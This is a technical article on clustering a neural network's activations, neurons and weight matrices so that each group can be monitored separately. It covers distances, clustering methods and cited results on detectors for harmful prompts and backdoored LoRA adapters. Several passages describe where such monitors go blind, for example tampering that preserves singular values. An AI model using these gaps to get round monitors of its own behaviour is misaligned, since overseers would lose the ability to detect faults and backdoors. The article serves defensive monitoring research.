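# Grouping Neural Network Activations, Neurons and Weight Matrices for Separate Monitoring

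## What is grouped, and why a group gets its own monitor

A neural network's behaviour comes from a large set of numbers learned in training, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. As it processes an input, the network computes many intermediate numbers, which its operator can record. A monitor is a rule that checks the network's internal numbers and either raises an alarm or lets the input pass. Engineers build monitors to catch inputs unlike the training data, or attempts to make a language model produce harmful text. Some monitors instead check the learned numbers for tampering.

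The simplest design uses one measure of what is normal and one threshold for all of a network's activations, neurons and weight matrices. Another design sorts them into groups first and gives each group its own measure and threshold. This takes more work, and is worthwhile only when the groups differ enough that a shared standard would give misleading results.

### The parts of a small network

*Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) describes the layout of a language model small enough for its parts to be counted. The model reads up to 256 characters of text and predicts the next one. Like nearly all current language models, it is a transformer, a network that treats text as a sequence of tokens and passes every token through the same series of layers, or stages of computation. Tokens are usually words or pieces of words, but here they are single characters. This model has four layers.

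After each layer, the network holds a list of 384 numbers for every character, called an activation vector. A text of 256 characters produces 256 of these vectors per layer, or 1,024 across the four layers. Because every vector has 384 numbers, each is a point in the same 384-dimensional space, where the vectors for two characters can be close together or far apart.

A weight matrix is a table of learned numbers that turns one activation vector into the next. Each row produces one output number, which is the sum of the incoming vector's entries, each multiplied by the matching entry of the row. The example has six weight matrices in each of its four layers, and these 24 matrices hold nearly all of the layers' 7.1 million learned numbers.

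Two of the six matrices belong to the layer's multilayer perceptron, or MLP. The first expands the 384 numbers to 1,536, a simple function then pushes negative values towards zero, and the second matrix compresses the result back to 384. Each of the 1,536 positions in the middle is a neuron, which outputs a single number for a given input. The whole network has 6,144 neurons. Many older networks use a different function, the ReLU, which sets every negative value to exactly zero, so each neuron is either on or off for a given input.

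The other four matrices are used in attention, which brings in information from earlier characters. Six attention heads run in parallel. Each head compares the current character with the earlier ones, turns the comparison into weights, and uses them to average the information from the earlier positions. Q and K (query and key) produce the numbers for the comparison, V (value) produces the information to be averaged, and O (output) writes the result back. Some heads have an identifiable function. An induction head, for example, finds an earlier occurrence of the current character and copies what came after it.

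After a network is trained, researchers can train a second one, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite each of the first network's activation vectors as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. The entries in this list are the SAE features, and they are not part of the original network. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) examines some models for which an SAE turns an activation vector of 4,096 numbers into a list of 16,384 features, with about 100 of them active on an average input.

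The extra machinery is needed because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the evidence and concluded that neurons, heads and layers are not the natural pieces of a network. That conclusion now looks too strong for neurons, because *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with SAE features. This makes it more reasonable to group neurons directly.

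### Inputs, neurons and matrices

A layer's activations can be arranged in a table with one row for every character that has passed through the layer and one column for every neuron in it. Clustering the rows groups inputs, while clustering the columns groups neurons. Researchers call both "clustering activations", which causes much confusion. The weight matrices are not in the table because they don't change with the input.

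When the objects are activation vectors, the groups are kinds of input. In the character model, vectors from inside numbers might form one group and vectors from line endings another. The monitor stores a summary of each group, often just the centroid, which is the average of its members. It compares a new input's vector with the nearest group only and gives the input an anomaly score, which is higher the less the vector resembles those from normal data. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a guard for software built on language models, does this with two groups, safe and unsafe prompts. It measures how many standard deviations a new prompt is from each group's average and uses the smaller figure. A prompt far from both averages is flagged as unfamiliar, whether or not it is harmful. AdaptiveGuard's groups come from labels, whereas Chen and colleagues use a clustering algorithm to find groups among activations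 on safe text alone.

When the objects are neurons, each group is a set of units that stays the same for every input. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran ten million prompts through Llama-3.1-8B and linked neurons that repeatedly mattered for the same predictions. One resulting group has six neurons, spread over six layers, that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". Given "Diagnostic services play an", the model's first choice is "essential", with a probability of 0.75. When the six neurons are ablated, or switched off, its first choice is "crucial". Shilov and colleagues use their groups to explain predictions and don't use them for monitoring, but a group like this would need its own monitor because the same six layers contain 86,016 neurons, and an average over all of them would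 hide a fault in these six. Neurons can also be grouped by the strong weights that connect them, which doesn't require running any inputs.

Weight matrices are grouped by kind of layer or head, and the monitor checks the network itself. A matrix is usually described by its spectrum, the set of singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches a vector along each of its main directions. *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares eleven models for several languages, all built on the GPT-2 design. In the O matrices and the matrices that compress the MLP's output, total weight rises almost linearly with depth, while fewer directions carry a large share of it. A single size limit for every layer would therefore either flag healthy late layers or be too loose to catch most faults in early ones.

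Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, used the distinction between kinds of matrix to detect malicious LoRA adapters. A LoRA adapter is a small add-on to a language model's weights that people share online, and a malicious one can hide a backdoor, which is bad behaviour that appears only when a secret trigger is present. They computed five spectral statistics for each of the Q, K, V and O matrices, 20 numbers per adapter, and trained a simple classifier on them. It classified every test adapter correctly across three model families. The monitoring is only partly separate, because each kind of matrix has its own statistics but a single classifier uses all 20.

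### How a single rule misses

Suppose that normal data, measured along one axis, form two groups of equal size, centred at -5 and +5, each with a standard deviation of 1. The overall mean is 0 and the overall standard deviation is about 5.1, the square root of 5² + 1².

A monitor that treats all the data as one group scores an input by its distance from 0. An input at exactly 0 gets the lowest possible score, so it looks more typical than any normal input. Yet it lies 5 standard deviations from the centroid of either group, where practically no normal input lands. No threshold fixes this, because any threshold low enough to flag 0 flags every other input too. Monitors are usually judged by AUROC, the chance that a random harmful input scores above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the harmful inputs are at 0, this monitor's AUROC is 0. A monitor that measures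 distance to the nearer centroid gives those inputs a score of 5, while 99.7% of normal inputs score below 3, so its AUROC is very nearly 1.

The single rule also misses unusual inputs at the outer edges. Its alarm is set at 3 standard deviations, or about 15.3, so an input at 12 passes even though it lies 7 of the nearer group's own standard deviations beyond that group.

That proves a single rule can fail. How often it fails in real networks has to be measured, and the first measured differences are modest. On five language models with at least eight billion parameters, Chen and colleagues compared a monitor that fits one Gaussian to the safe activations with one that fits a mixture of several. Mean AUROC was 0.893 for the single Gaussian and 0.903 for the mixture. The difference varied widely between models. The mixture scored 0.082 higher on GPT-oss-20B and 0.040 lower on Gemma 4 26B.

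### A short history

People looked for groups in activations long before they built monitors on them. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, ran cluster analyses on a network that predicted the next symbol in a string. The best-known early case is from Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, who trained a network with 150 hidden units (neurons between input and output) to predict the next word in 10,000 sentences of two or three words. The vocabulary had 29 words, encoded without any information about grammar or meaning. Elman averaged the activation vectors for each word and clustered the 29 averages, and the resulting tree separated verbs from nouns, then animate nouns from inanimate ones. Much later, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, built a monitor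 that stored the on/off patterns of a late layer for each class (each label an image classifier can predict) and raised a warning when a new pattern was unlike any stored one. In the same year, *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) sorted weight matrices into "5+1 phases" by their spectra, and Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, divided neurons into groups by the strength of their connections. The work on language models is recent. *AdaptiveGuard* dates from 2025, and the detectors of Chen and colleagues and the neuron groups of Shilov and colleagues date from 2026.

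### What grouping costs

Each group needs its own examples. To measure distance in standard deviations along every direction, a monitor needs the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of axes varies together. For the 384 axes of the character model, that matrix contains 73,920 separate numbers, and the calculation fails unless there are more than 384 vectors to estimate them from. Larger models need more vectors. Chen and colleagues had about 206,000 safe examples per model. Dividing them evenly into 100 groups would leave 2,060 per group, too few for a space of 4,096 axes. *AdaptiveGuard* avoids the problem by giving each of its two groups its own mean but using one covariance matrix for both, which assumes that the groups have the same shape.

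If each group gets its own threshold, there are also more thresholds to set. To keep the false positive rate (the share of harmless inputs that raise an alarm) at 1% in a group with 500 harmless examples, the threshold must be among the five highest scores, and a different sample of 500 could give a very different threshold.

The main drawback of grouping is that it assumes the groups exist. An algorithm set to find two groups will return two, whatever the data look like. For example, the common method k-means places centroids so that points lie close to the nearest one. On a single bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 5.1, it would split the data at 0 and put its centroids near -4.1 and +4.1. The rule that fixed the monitor in the two-group case would then make it worse, because an input at 0, the most typical value, would score as more anomalous than an input at 4.1.

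Even where some structure exists, the number of groups can be a matter of judgement. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) clusters the attention heads of ESM-C, a language model for proteins. One standard criterion supports three groups and another supports two. The paper uses three because those groups were easier to interpret, which is a fair reason when the aim is to explain a network but a weaker one when an alarm will depend on the grouping.

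Elman's tree could group nouns together even if the network had learned nothing, a problem that Tony Plate pointed out and Elman recorded in a footnote. The hidden activations depend heavily on the preceding words, and nouns tend to follow the same words as other nouns, so averaging over all contexts can give every noun nearly the same vector. To address this, Elman clustered the individual occurrences and checked whether each one was still closest to others of its own type.

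### The order of the work

Building a grouped monitor starts with choosing a distance measure, because a clustering algorithm needs a definition of similarity. The next step is to choose the clustering method and the number of groups. Before anything depends on the groups, they need to be checked against a null model, a random or shuffled version of the data or the network that shows how much structure appears by chance. Each group that passes this check can have its own monitor, fitted to its members. Setting the thresholds requires harmless examples that weren't used in the fitting, since a monitor tends to score its own training data as more normal than new data of the same kind. The last step, which many projects never reach, is to intervene on the network group by group, for example by ablating one set of neurons and leaving the rest alone. A mistaken group does more harm in an intervention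 than in an alarm, because the intervention changes what the network does on every input that relies on those neurons.

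## Choosing a distance between components

The distance used affects which groups a clustering algorithm finds. A monitor also needs a distance to score new inputs, and the best one for scoring may differ from the best one for grouping.

### Activation vectors

The Euclidean (L2) distance between vectors x and y is the straight-line distance between them, √Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)². The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences, Σ|xᵢ − yᵢ|. Squaring gives large differences more weight in the L2 distance. For example, one difference of 10 and a hundred differences of 1 give the same L2 distance, but the hundred small differences give an L1 distance ten times as large.

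Unlike these two distances, the Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much each coordinate normally varies. For a point x, it is √((x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ)), where μ is the mean of the normal data and C is their covariance matrix. If the coordinates vary independently, this means dividing each coordinate's difference from the mean by its standard deviation, then taking the Euclidean distance.

Suppose the mean is at the origin and the standard deviations along two axes are 3 and 0.5. The point (3, 0) has a Euclidean distance of 3 from the mean, and the point (0, 1.5) has a distance of 1.5. But 3 units is one standard deviation on the first axis, and 1.5 units is three standard deviations on the second. The Mahalanobis distances are therefore 1 and 3, which reverses the order. With a threshold of 2, a monitor using Euclidean distance would flag (3, 0) and miss (0, 1.5), the more unusual point.

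According to *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020), the Mahalanobis distance was the standard anomaly score for image classifiers by 2020 because it had outperformed scores based on Euclidean distance. But ranking inputs by Mahalanobis distance is the same as ranking them by how unlikely they are under a single Gaussian (*How is BERT surprised?*, 2021). If normal data form several groups, using one Mahalanobis distance for all of them fails in the same way as the single rule in the two-group example above.

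The covariance matrix also becomes very large, with about 134 million separate entries for 16,384 SAE features. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tried a smaller version that treats the features as independent and needs only one variance for each. That version can't detect an unusual combination of features if each feature is at an ordinary strength.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors. It divides the sum of the products xᵢyᵢ by the product of the vectors' lengths, giving 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Subtracting it from 1 turns it into a distance. Cosine similarity ignores length, so (1, 1) and (10, 10) count as identical, and a monitor that relies on it will miss an input that produces the usual pattern at ten times the usual strength.

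The remaining measures depend only on which entries are active, meaning above zero, and not on how strongly. They suit SAE features and ReLU neurons, which are often exactly zero. Hamming distance counts the positions where one vector is active and the other is not. Jaccard overlap divides the number of entries active in both vectors by the number active in at least one. If two vectors have 100 active entries each and share 99 of them, their Hamming distance is 2 and their Jaccard overlap is 0.98. If they have one active entry each and share none, the Hamming distance is still 2 but the overlap is 0.

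### When one coordinate dominates

The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine of 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999, because they share a large first coordinate. Without that coordinate they are (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose cosine is 0.

Real language models have coordinates like this, though their prevalence varies. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) split the cosine similarity of token vectors into each coordinate's contribution and found that a few "rogue" dimensions dominated it. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) studied the effects using 19 similarity measures on 19 models that turn sentences into vectors. In GPT-2, a single coordinate held 41% of the variance, and two random sentences had an average cosine of 0.996.

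Parupudi scored pairs of sentences from seven datasets and compared the ranking with the datasets' labels, using a rank correlation in which 1 is perfect agreement. In nine of the 19 models, one coordinate accounted for more than 1% of the variance. Cosine averaged only 0.324 on these nine. The best alternative improved on cosine by 0.055, a measure that compares the rank order of the coordinates rather than their values by 0.053, and L1 by 0.028. Euclidean distance did slightly worse than cosine. On the other ten models, the best alternative improved on cosine by just 0.001.

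Removing the ten directions with the most variance raised cosine's average on the nine models from 0.324 to 0.417 and almost eliminated the advantage of the other measures. Removing ten random directions had little effect. But on the ten models with more even variance, removing the top directions made cosine slightly worse, because those directions carried useful information.

The share of variance in the largest coordinate is therefore worth checking before using cosine on a model's raw activations. Parupudi's test was about sentence similarity, though, and removing a direction calls for extra caution in monitoring, because a harmful input may differ from normal ones along that direction.

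### Why distances bunch together

With many coordinates, the distances between random points become nearly equal. Lopez Fune (2026) derives this in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*. Suppose two vectors have m independent coordinates, and the squared difference in each has mean a and standard deviation s. The squared distance is the sum of these m terms, so the distance averages about √(ma). The sum's standard deviation is s√m, but taking the square root cancels the growth with m, so the standard deviation of the distance stays near s/(2√a). Relative to the average distance, the spread is about s/(2a√m), which shrinks towards zero as m grows.

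For coordinates drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, a is 2 and s is √8. The distance then averages 24.5 in 300 dimensions and 90.5 in 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 1 in both cases. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, drew 10,000 such distances in 300 dimensions, and none was below 20.

Anomaly scores, including Mahalanobis distance, become less sensitive to a change along one axis as the number of axes grows. If normal data have a standard deviation of 1 on each of 300 independent axes, an input's squared distance from the mean averages 300, with a standard deviation of about 24.5. Moving an input 5 standard deviations along one axis adds about 25. The input would be a clear anomaly on that axis alone, but its overall score is only about one standard deviation above average. With 4,096 axes, the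 same move raises the score by less than 0.3 standard deviations.

Nielsen and colleagues measured distances between the final activation vectors of short texts in five language models. The distances bunched, but less tightly than in the simulation, because the coordinates of real activations are not independent. The researchers also found "hubs", vectors that were among the nearest neighbours of many texts with unrelated meanings. A clustering method that links nearest neighbours could form a group around a hub even though the group's members have little in common.

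The number of directions along which the data vary matters more to how serious the problem is than the number of entries in each vector. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) examined language models whose activation vectors have 4,096 entries in every layer and found that the separation between vectors still changed from layer to layer.

Scaling every coordinate to the same standard deviation stops large ones from dominating, but it doesn't prevent bunching and can make it worse, since more coordinates now contribute noise. Projecting onto a few directions reduces the noise, but choosing them requires guessing where anomalies will appear. If the monitor in the example kept 20 of its 300 axes, including the one that moved, the input would score about 4 standard deviations above average. If it dropped that axis, it would miss the anomaly.

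Sparse features let each group have its own small set of directions. Chen and colleagues took the 400 SAE features most often active in each group of safe inputs. In a typical group, 22 directions accounted for 90% of the variance in those features on Llama 3 8B, and 20 did on Qwen3-8B. Scoring inputs on a small set of common features, the same set for every group, raised their detector's AUROC from 0.781 to 0.900 on GPT-oss-20B and from 0.766 to 0.856 on Gemma 4 26B, but changed it by 0.014 or less on the other four models.

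### A direct test of three distances

The appendix of the same paper compares L2, L1 and Hamming distance for grouping safe inputs. The detector groups these inputs by their SAE features with k-means and scores a new input by its L1 distance from the nearest centroid. Only the grouping distance changed between runs. The results are AUROCs averaged over three categories of harmful input.

| Model | L2 | L1 | Hamming |
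|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.745 | 0.748 | 0.759 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.914 | 0.817 | 0.785 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.937 | 0.914 | 0.860 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.915 | 0.882 | 0.902 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.900 | 0.839 | 0.897 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.762 | 0.776 | 0.731 |

On equal terms, L2 scores highest on three of the six models, Hamming on two and L1 on one. L2's best run also beat the other two distances on GPT-oss-20B, but it scored inputs on only 50 features, a setting that the L1 and Hamming runs didn't try. Another experiment in the appendix ran L2 on that model with the same choices as the others and reached 0.851, well below Hamming's 0.897.

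L2's largest lead, on Ministral, is also fragile. Increasing the number of groups from 50 to 100 cut its AUROC there from 0.914 to 0.768, a bigger change than any caused by the choice of distance. Each configuration ran only once. L2 is a reasonable default for grouping SAE features, but these results don't justify using it without trying the other distances.

The evidence against ignoring activation strength is better for scoring than for grouping. Chen and colleagues listed the features active in most of a group's safe inputs and those active in most of the harmful inputs assigned to the same group. The median Jaccard overlap between the lists was at least 0.94 on every model. Harmful inputs mostly activated the same features as safe ones, but at different strengths, and Hamming distance would discard that difference. The comparison covered only features that are common on safe text, so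 it would have missed any rare features that only harmful inputs activate. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tried to detect such features with a score that counts active features that never appeared in trusted data.

For scoring, L1 and L2 distances gave similar results, never more than 0.035 apart. Giving each group its own Mahalanobis distance was the best choice on Gemma but the worst on four of the six models. On Qwen3-8B it scored 0.770, against 0.917 for L2. Chen and colleagues attribute the poor results to poor covariance estimates, since each group has few examples.

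### Neurons

The usual way to compare two neurons is to correlate their outputs over many inputs. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) matched neurons this way across four image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. They chose correlation because it doesn't depend on scale. A neuron whose output is always ten times another's has a correlation of 1 with it.

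Correlation can miss nonlinear relationships, so Li and colleagues repeated the matching with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one neuron's output reveals about the other's, whether or not the relationship is linear. In the first layer, seven of the eight best-matched pairs stayed the same.

Both measures describe when neurons respond but not how those responses affect the network's output. Two neurons could detect the same curved stroke in a handwritten digit, with one raising the network's score for "3" and the other raising its score for "8". Their activations would correlate perfectly even though they affect different outputs.

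Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, tested how much this choice matters. They used two "upstream" measures, which depend on how inputs drive the neurons. One was the covariance of the neurons' activations, and the other was whether small changes to the same pixels affected both neurons. They also used two "downstream" measures. One compared how small changes in each neuron altered the network's ten output scores, and the other measured how much one neuron's effect on the network's error depended on the other neuron's activity. They used each of the four with and without adjustment for scale, which gave eight measures.

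Lange and colleagues used each of the eight measures to cluster every layer separately in 249 small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The upstream measures usually produced similar groups, and so did the downstream measures. The two families agreed little with each other, even though the neurons and the clustering method were the same.

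In the same analysis of 500 untrained networks, the downstream measures already agreed with one another, so their agreement isn't evidence that training created the groups. Agreement among the upstream measures appeared only after training. These networks are tiny by current standards, and the size of the gap may differ in a language model.

The choice of distance should depend on what the groups are for. An upstream measure suits a monitor for unusual inputs, which needs groups of neurons that respond together. Someone who plans to switch off a group should use a downstream measure, because they need to know how its neurons affect the output. The links that Shilov and colleagues drew between neurons depend on the model's predictions, so they are closer to a downstream measure.

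### Weight matrices

The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so comparing two weight matrices entry by entry can be misleading. Suppose a network has two inputs and two ReLU neurons. The rows of its first weight matrix are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each neuron receives one input. The output is 2 times the first neuron plus 3 times the second. Swapping the neurons changes the rows to (0, 1) and (1, 0) and the output weights from (2, 3) to (3, 2). The network still computes the same function, but the cosine between the old and new first matrices is 0.

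Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, showed this in one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The layer's MLP weights had a cosine similarity of about 1.000 with those of the version trained to follow instructions. Randomly reordering the layer's 8,960 neurons lowered the cosine to 0.002 but left the layer's output unchanged apart from rounding error. In three models, reordering the attention heads lowered the cosine for the attention weights from nearly 1 to between 0.07 and 0.15.

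Entry-by-entry comparison still works when the neurons are in the same order in both matrices. In the eight pairs that Wang compared, the cosine between a base model and its instruction-following version was at least 0.99 in every layer. An engineer checking a model for tampering can therefore compare it directly with a trusted copy. The method fails for separately trained models and for the MLP matrices of different layers in the same model, because neuron 12 in one layer has no special relation to neuron 12 in another.

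One remedy is to line the neurons up first. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) describes each neuron by its incoming and outgoing weights, then finds the one-to-one matching with the smallest total squared difference. Reordering is not enough for attention layers because, according to *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (2025), their internal vectors can also rotate without affecting the model's behaviour.

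### Spectra

Another remedy is to compare only the singular values, which stay the same when neurons change order or the internal axes rotate. There are several ways to measure the distance between two sets of singular values.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares histograms. Let p and q be the shares of the two spectra that fall in each bin, and let r be the average of p and q. The divergence is ½Σp log(p/r) + ½Σq log(q/r), which runs from 0 for identical histograms to log 2, about 0.69, for histograms that don't overlap. The divergence ignores how far apart the bins are. With bins 0.1 wide, a matrix whose singular values are all 1.05 is at the maximum distance from one whose values are all 1.15, and equally far from one whose values are all 9.05.

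The Wasserstein distance depends on how far one set of values would have to move to match the other. When two matrices have the same number of singular values, the simplest version sorts both lists and averages the absolute differences position by position. In the example, the distances are 0.1 and 8. *Power Spectrum Signatures of Graphs* (2025) defines the Wasserstein distance with quantiles, which also works for lists of different lengths, and uses it partly because small disturbances have little effect on it.

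Differences in scale can distort the distance between two spectra. *A Generative Model of Complex Networks Using Graphons and Neural Inverse Operators* (2026) uses the Wasserstein distance on eigenvalues that always lie between 0 and 2, whatever the network's size. The singular values of a weight matrix have no such limits, so a matrix with larger weights looks distant even if its spectrum has the same shape. Dividing each spectrum by its mean removes this effect but also hides real changes in overall size. Some changes of scale don't affect behaviour. Wang multiplied some of a layer's numbers and divided others to compensate, which generally alters the singular values but leaves the function intact.

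Another comparison reduces each matrix to a single number, α, by fitting a power law in which the density of the largest eigenvalues is proportional to λ^(−α). The distance between two matrices is the difference between their values of α. This distance ignores the smaller eigenvalues, and fitting software will return an exponent even if the largest ones don't follow a power law.

All of these measures discard the singular vectors, the directions along which the matrix stretches its input. A matrix that triples only the first of two coordinates has the same singular values, 3 and 1, as one that triples only the second, so every spectral distance between them is 0. A monitor based on spectra alone would miss tampering that changed a matrix's singular vectors but not its singular values. An engineer who has a trusted copy of the matrix can compare the leading singular vectors as well.

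### Which distance to use

| Object | Distance or similarity | What it ignores | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation vector | Euclidean (L2) | The normal spread of each coordinate | Coordinates have similar scales; a first choice for grouping SAE features |
| Activation vector | L1 | The normal spread of each coordinate | A few large differences would dominate L2 |
| Activation vector | Cosine | Length | Variance is spread evenly and strength doesn't matter |
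| Activation vector | Mahalanobis | Any grouping within the data used to fit it | One roughly Gaussian group with many more examples than coordinates |
| SAE features or ReLU outputs | Hamming | Strength, and how many active entries the vectors share | Grouping by which entries are active |
| SAE features or ReLU outputs | Jaccard overlap | Strength | Vectors differ in how many entries are active |
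| Neuron | Correlation of activations | Scale, curved relationships and effects on the output | Monitoring for unusual inputs |
| Neuron | Downstream influence | Which inputs activate the neuron | Planning an ablation or other intervention |
| Weight matrix | Entry-by-entry cosine | Overall size; it also assumes matching neuron order | Comparing a model with a trusted copy |
| Spectrum | Jensen-Shannon divergence | How far apart the bins are, and singular vectors | Comparing the shapes of spectra on a common scale |
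| Spectrum | Wasserstein | Singular vectors | The size of a shift in singular values matters |
| Spectrum | Difference of fitted exponents | Everything outside the tail, and singular vectors | The tails really follow a power law |

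## Choosing a clustering method and the number of groups

Every clustering method assumes that groups have a certain shape. If the groups in the data have a different shape, the method still returns groups, but a monitor built on them will measure distances from the wrong centres. It therefore makes sense to choose the method before the number of groups.

### K-means

K-means looks for the k centroids that minimise the within-group sum of squares, the total squared Euclidean distance from each point to its nearest centroid. Finding the best centroids exactly is usually too slow. The standard algorithm, as described in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* (Schubert, 2022), instead alternates between assigning each point to its nearest centroid and moving each centroid to the average of its points. Neither step can increase the sum of squares, so the algorithm eventually stops, though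 not always at the best centroids.

You can run k-means by hand on six activation vectors with one entry each, whose values are 1, 2, 3, 8, 9 and 10. In this example, k is 2 and the starting centroids are 1 and 2, a poor choice.

1. The point at 1 joins the first centroid and the other five join the second. The averages are 1 and 6.4.
2. The halfway mark is now 3.7, so the points at 2 and 3 change groups. The new averages are 2 and 9.
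3. The halfway mark is now 5.5. No point changes groups, and the algorithm stops.

The within-group sum of squares is 4, compared with 77.5 for a single group centred at 5.5.

K-means weights every axis and every group equally, so it assumes round groups of similar width. Schubert shows it failing on stretched groups, curved groups, and neighbouring groups of very different widths. Some models' raw activations have dominant coordinates, and k-means tends to split the data along these even when the real groups differ along another coordinate.

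### Gaussian mixtures

A Gaussian mixture gives each group its own mean, covariance matrix and share of the data, so the groups can be ellipses of different sizes and orientations. The fitting procedure computes the probability that each point came from each group, then re-estimates each group's values with the points weighted by those probabilities. It repeats both steps until the values stop changing noticeably. K-means is the limiting case in which all groups are spheres of the same size and each point belongs entirely to one group.

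Suppose two groups of equal size have means of 0 and 10 and standard deviations of 1 and 3. A point at 4 is nearer to the first mean, so k-means puts it in the first group. But the point is 4 standard deviations from that mean and only 2 from the other, and the mixture model gives it a 99% probability of belonging to the second group.

A mixture with full covariance matrices has the drawback of requiring more numbers to be estimated than k-means. For vectors with 100 entries, each extra group adds 5,151 numbers to the mixture, but only 100 to k-means.

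### Spectral clustering

Spectral clustering starts from a graph in which each point is a node and the link between points i and j has a weight wᵢⱼ, which is larger for more similar points. Von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, sets out the steps:

1. Put the weights in a matrix W and each node's total link weight on the diagonal of a matrix D. The graph Laplacian is L = D − W.
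2. Find the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues.
3. Write these eigenvectors side by side as columns, so that each point has a row of k numbers.
4. Run k-means on the rows.

The method works because fᵀLf = ½Σwᵢⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ)² for any list f with one number per node. This sum is small when strongly linked nodes have similar numbers, and the eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues are the lists that make it smallest. If the graph consists of separate pieces, L has one zero eigenvalue for each piece.

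In the six-point example, linking points that are 1 apart produces two chains, 1–2–3 and 8–9–10. The eigenvalues of L are 0, 0, 1, 1, 3 and 3, with one zero for each chain. We can choose the eigenvectors for the zeros so that the first three points have the row (1, 0) and the others have (0, 1). K-means separates these rows immediately.

Spectral clustering can find groups of any shape as long as chains of similar neighbours connect the points in each group. For example, it can separate a ring from a disc inside it, which k-means can't do. But the eigenvectors cover only the points in the graph, and *A Tutorial on Discriminative Clustering and Mutual Information* (2025) notes that the method therefore can't place unseen ones. This is a serious limitation for a monitor that has to assign each new input to a group. An engineer can train a classifier on the grouped points to assign new ones,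 although the classifier may add errors. The limitation matters less for neurons or layers, because a trained network has a fixed set of them.

### Community detection

Community detection also groups the nodes of a graph. The usual score, modularity, compares the link weight inside each group with what random rewiring would produce if every node kept its total link weight:

Q = Σ [w/m − γ(d/2m)²]

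The sum runs over the groups, where m is the total link weight in the graph, w is the link weight inside a group, and d is the sum of the total link weights of that group's nodes. Raising the resolution setting γ increases the penalty for large groups, which produces more and smaller groups.

The Louvain algorithm starts with each node in its own group and moves nodes one at a time to the neighbouring group that raises Q the most. When no move raises Q, it treats each group as a single node and repeats. *From Louvain to Leiden* (2018) showed that Louvain can return disconnected groups, and introduced the Leiden algorithm, which guarantees connected ones.

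Both algorithms assume that links are denser inside groups than between them, but neither assumes that groups have a geometric shape. For example, in a graph of two triangles joined by one link, where every link has a weight of 1, treating the triangles as separate groups gives a Q of 0.36 at γ = 1, and merging them gives 0. Separate triangles remain the best grouping for any γ between about 0.29 and 2.33.

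This result depends on the size of the rest of the graph. If the same six nodes belong to a graph with 1,000 links but have no links to the other nodes, maximising Q at γ = 1 merges the triangles. Separating them requires a γ above about 41. Because of this effect, called modularity's resolution limit, the method can miss a small group of neurons in a large network.

### HDBSCAN

The methods so far normally put every point into a group. HDBSCAN looks for dense regions and can leave the remaining points ungrouped. McInnes and Healy (2017), in *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering*, describe it as follows:

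1. Find each point's core distance, which is the distance to, for example, its second-nearest neighbour. It is small in crowded regions.
2. Redefine the distance between two points as the largest of their two core distances and the ordinary distance between them. This moves isolated points further away.
3. Link all the points, then gradually lower a distance threshold and cut every link longer than it. If a piece that breaks off is smaller than a chosen minimum size, treat its points as dropouts and not as a new group.
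4. Score each group by how long its points stay together as the threshold falls, measured in units of 1/distance. Keep the non-overlapping groups with the highest total score.

If a seventh point at 30 is added to the earlier six and the minimum size is three, the new point drops out when the threshold falls below 21. The other six points split into two groups of three at a threshold of 5, and those groups break up at 2. Each group scores 3 × (1/2 − 1/5) = 0.9, so their total of 1.8 is higher than the undivided data's score of about 1.25. The point at 30 stays ungrouped. The best k-means solution with two groups is much worse, because it puts 30 in its own group and merges the other six points.

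On real networks, HDBSCAN often leaves most of the data ungrouped. One test applied it to the decoder vectors of SAE features, which are the directions the features add to an activation vector when active. For Gemma 2 2B, it left more than 90% of the features ungrouped in every layer. For GPT-2 Small, the best result grouped about 35% of the features, and only in one layer. Some groups were easy to interpret. One had 17 features for compass directions, and another had eight for the days of the week and the word "yesterday".

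Data can contain groups even when a clustering method leaves many features ungrouped, because density is hard to estimate when the distances between points are similar. But a monitor would need a fallback rule for the ungrouped features. If that rule covered 90% of all features, monitoring the groups separately might not help much.

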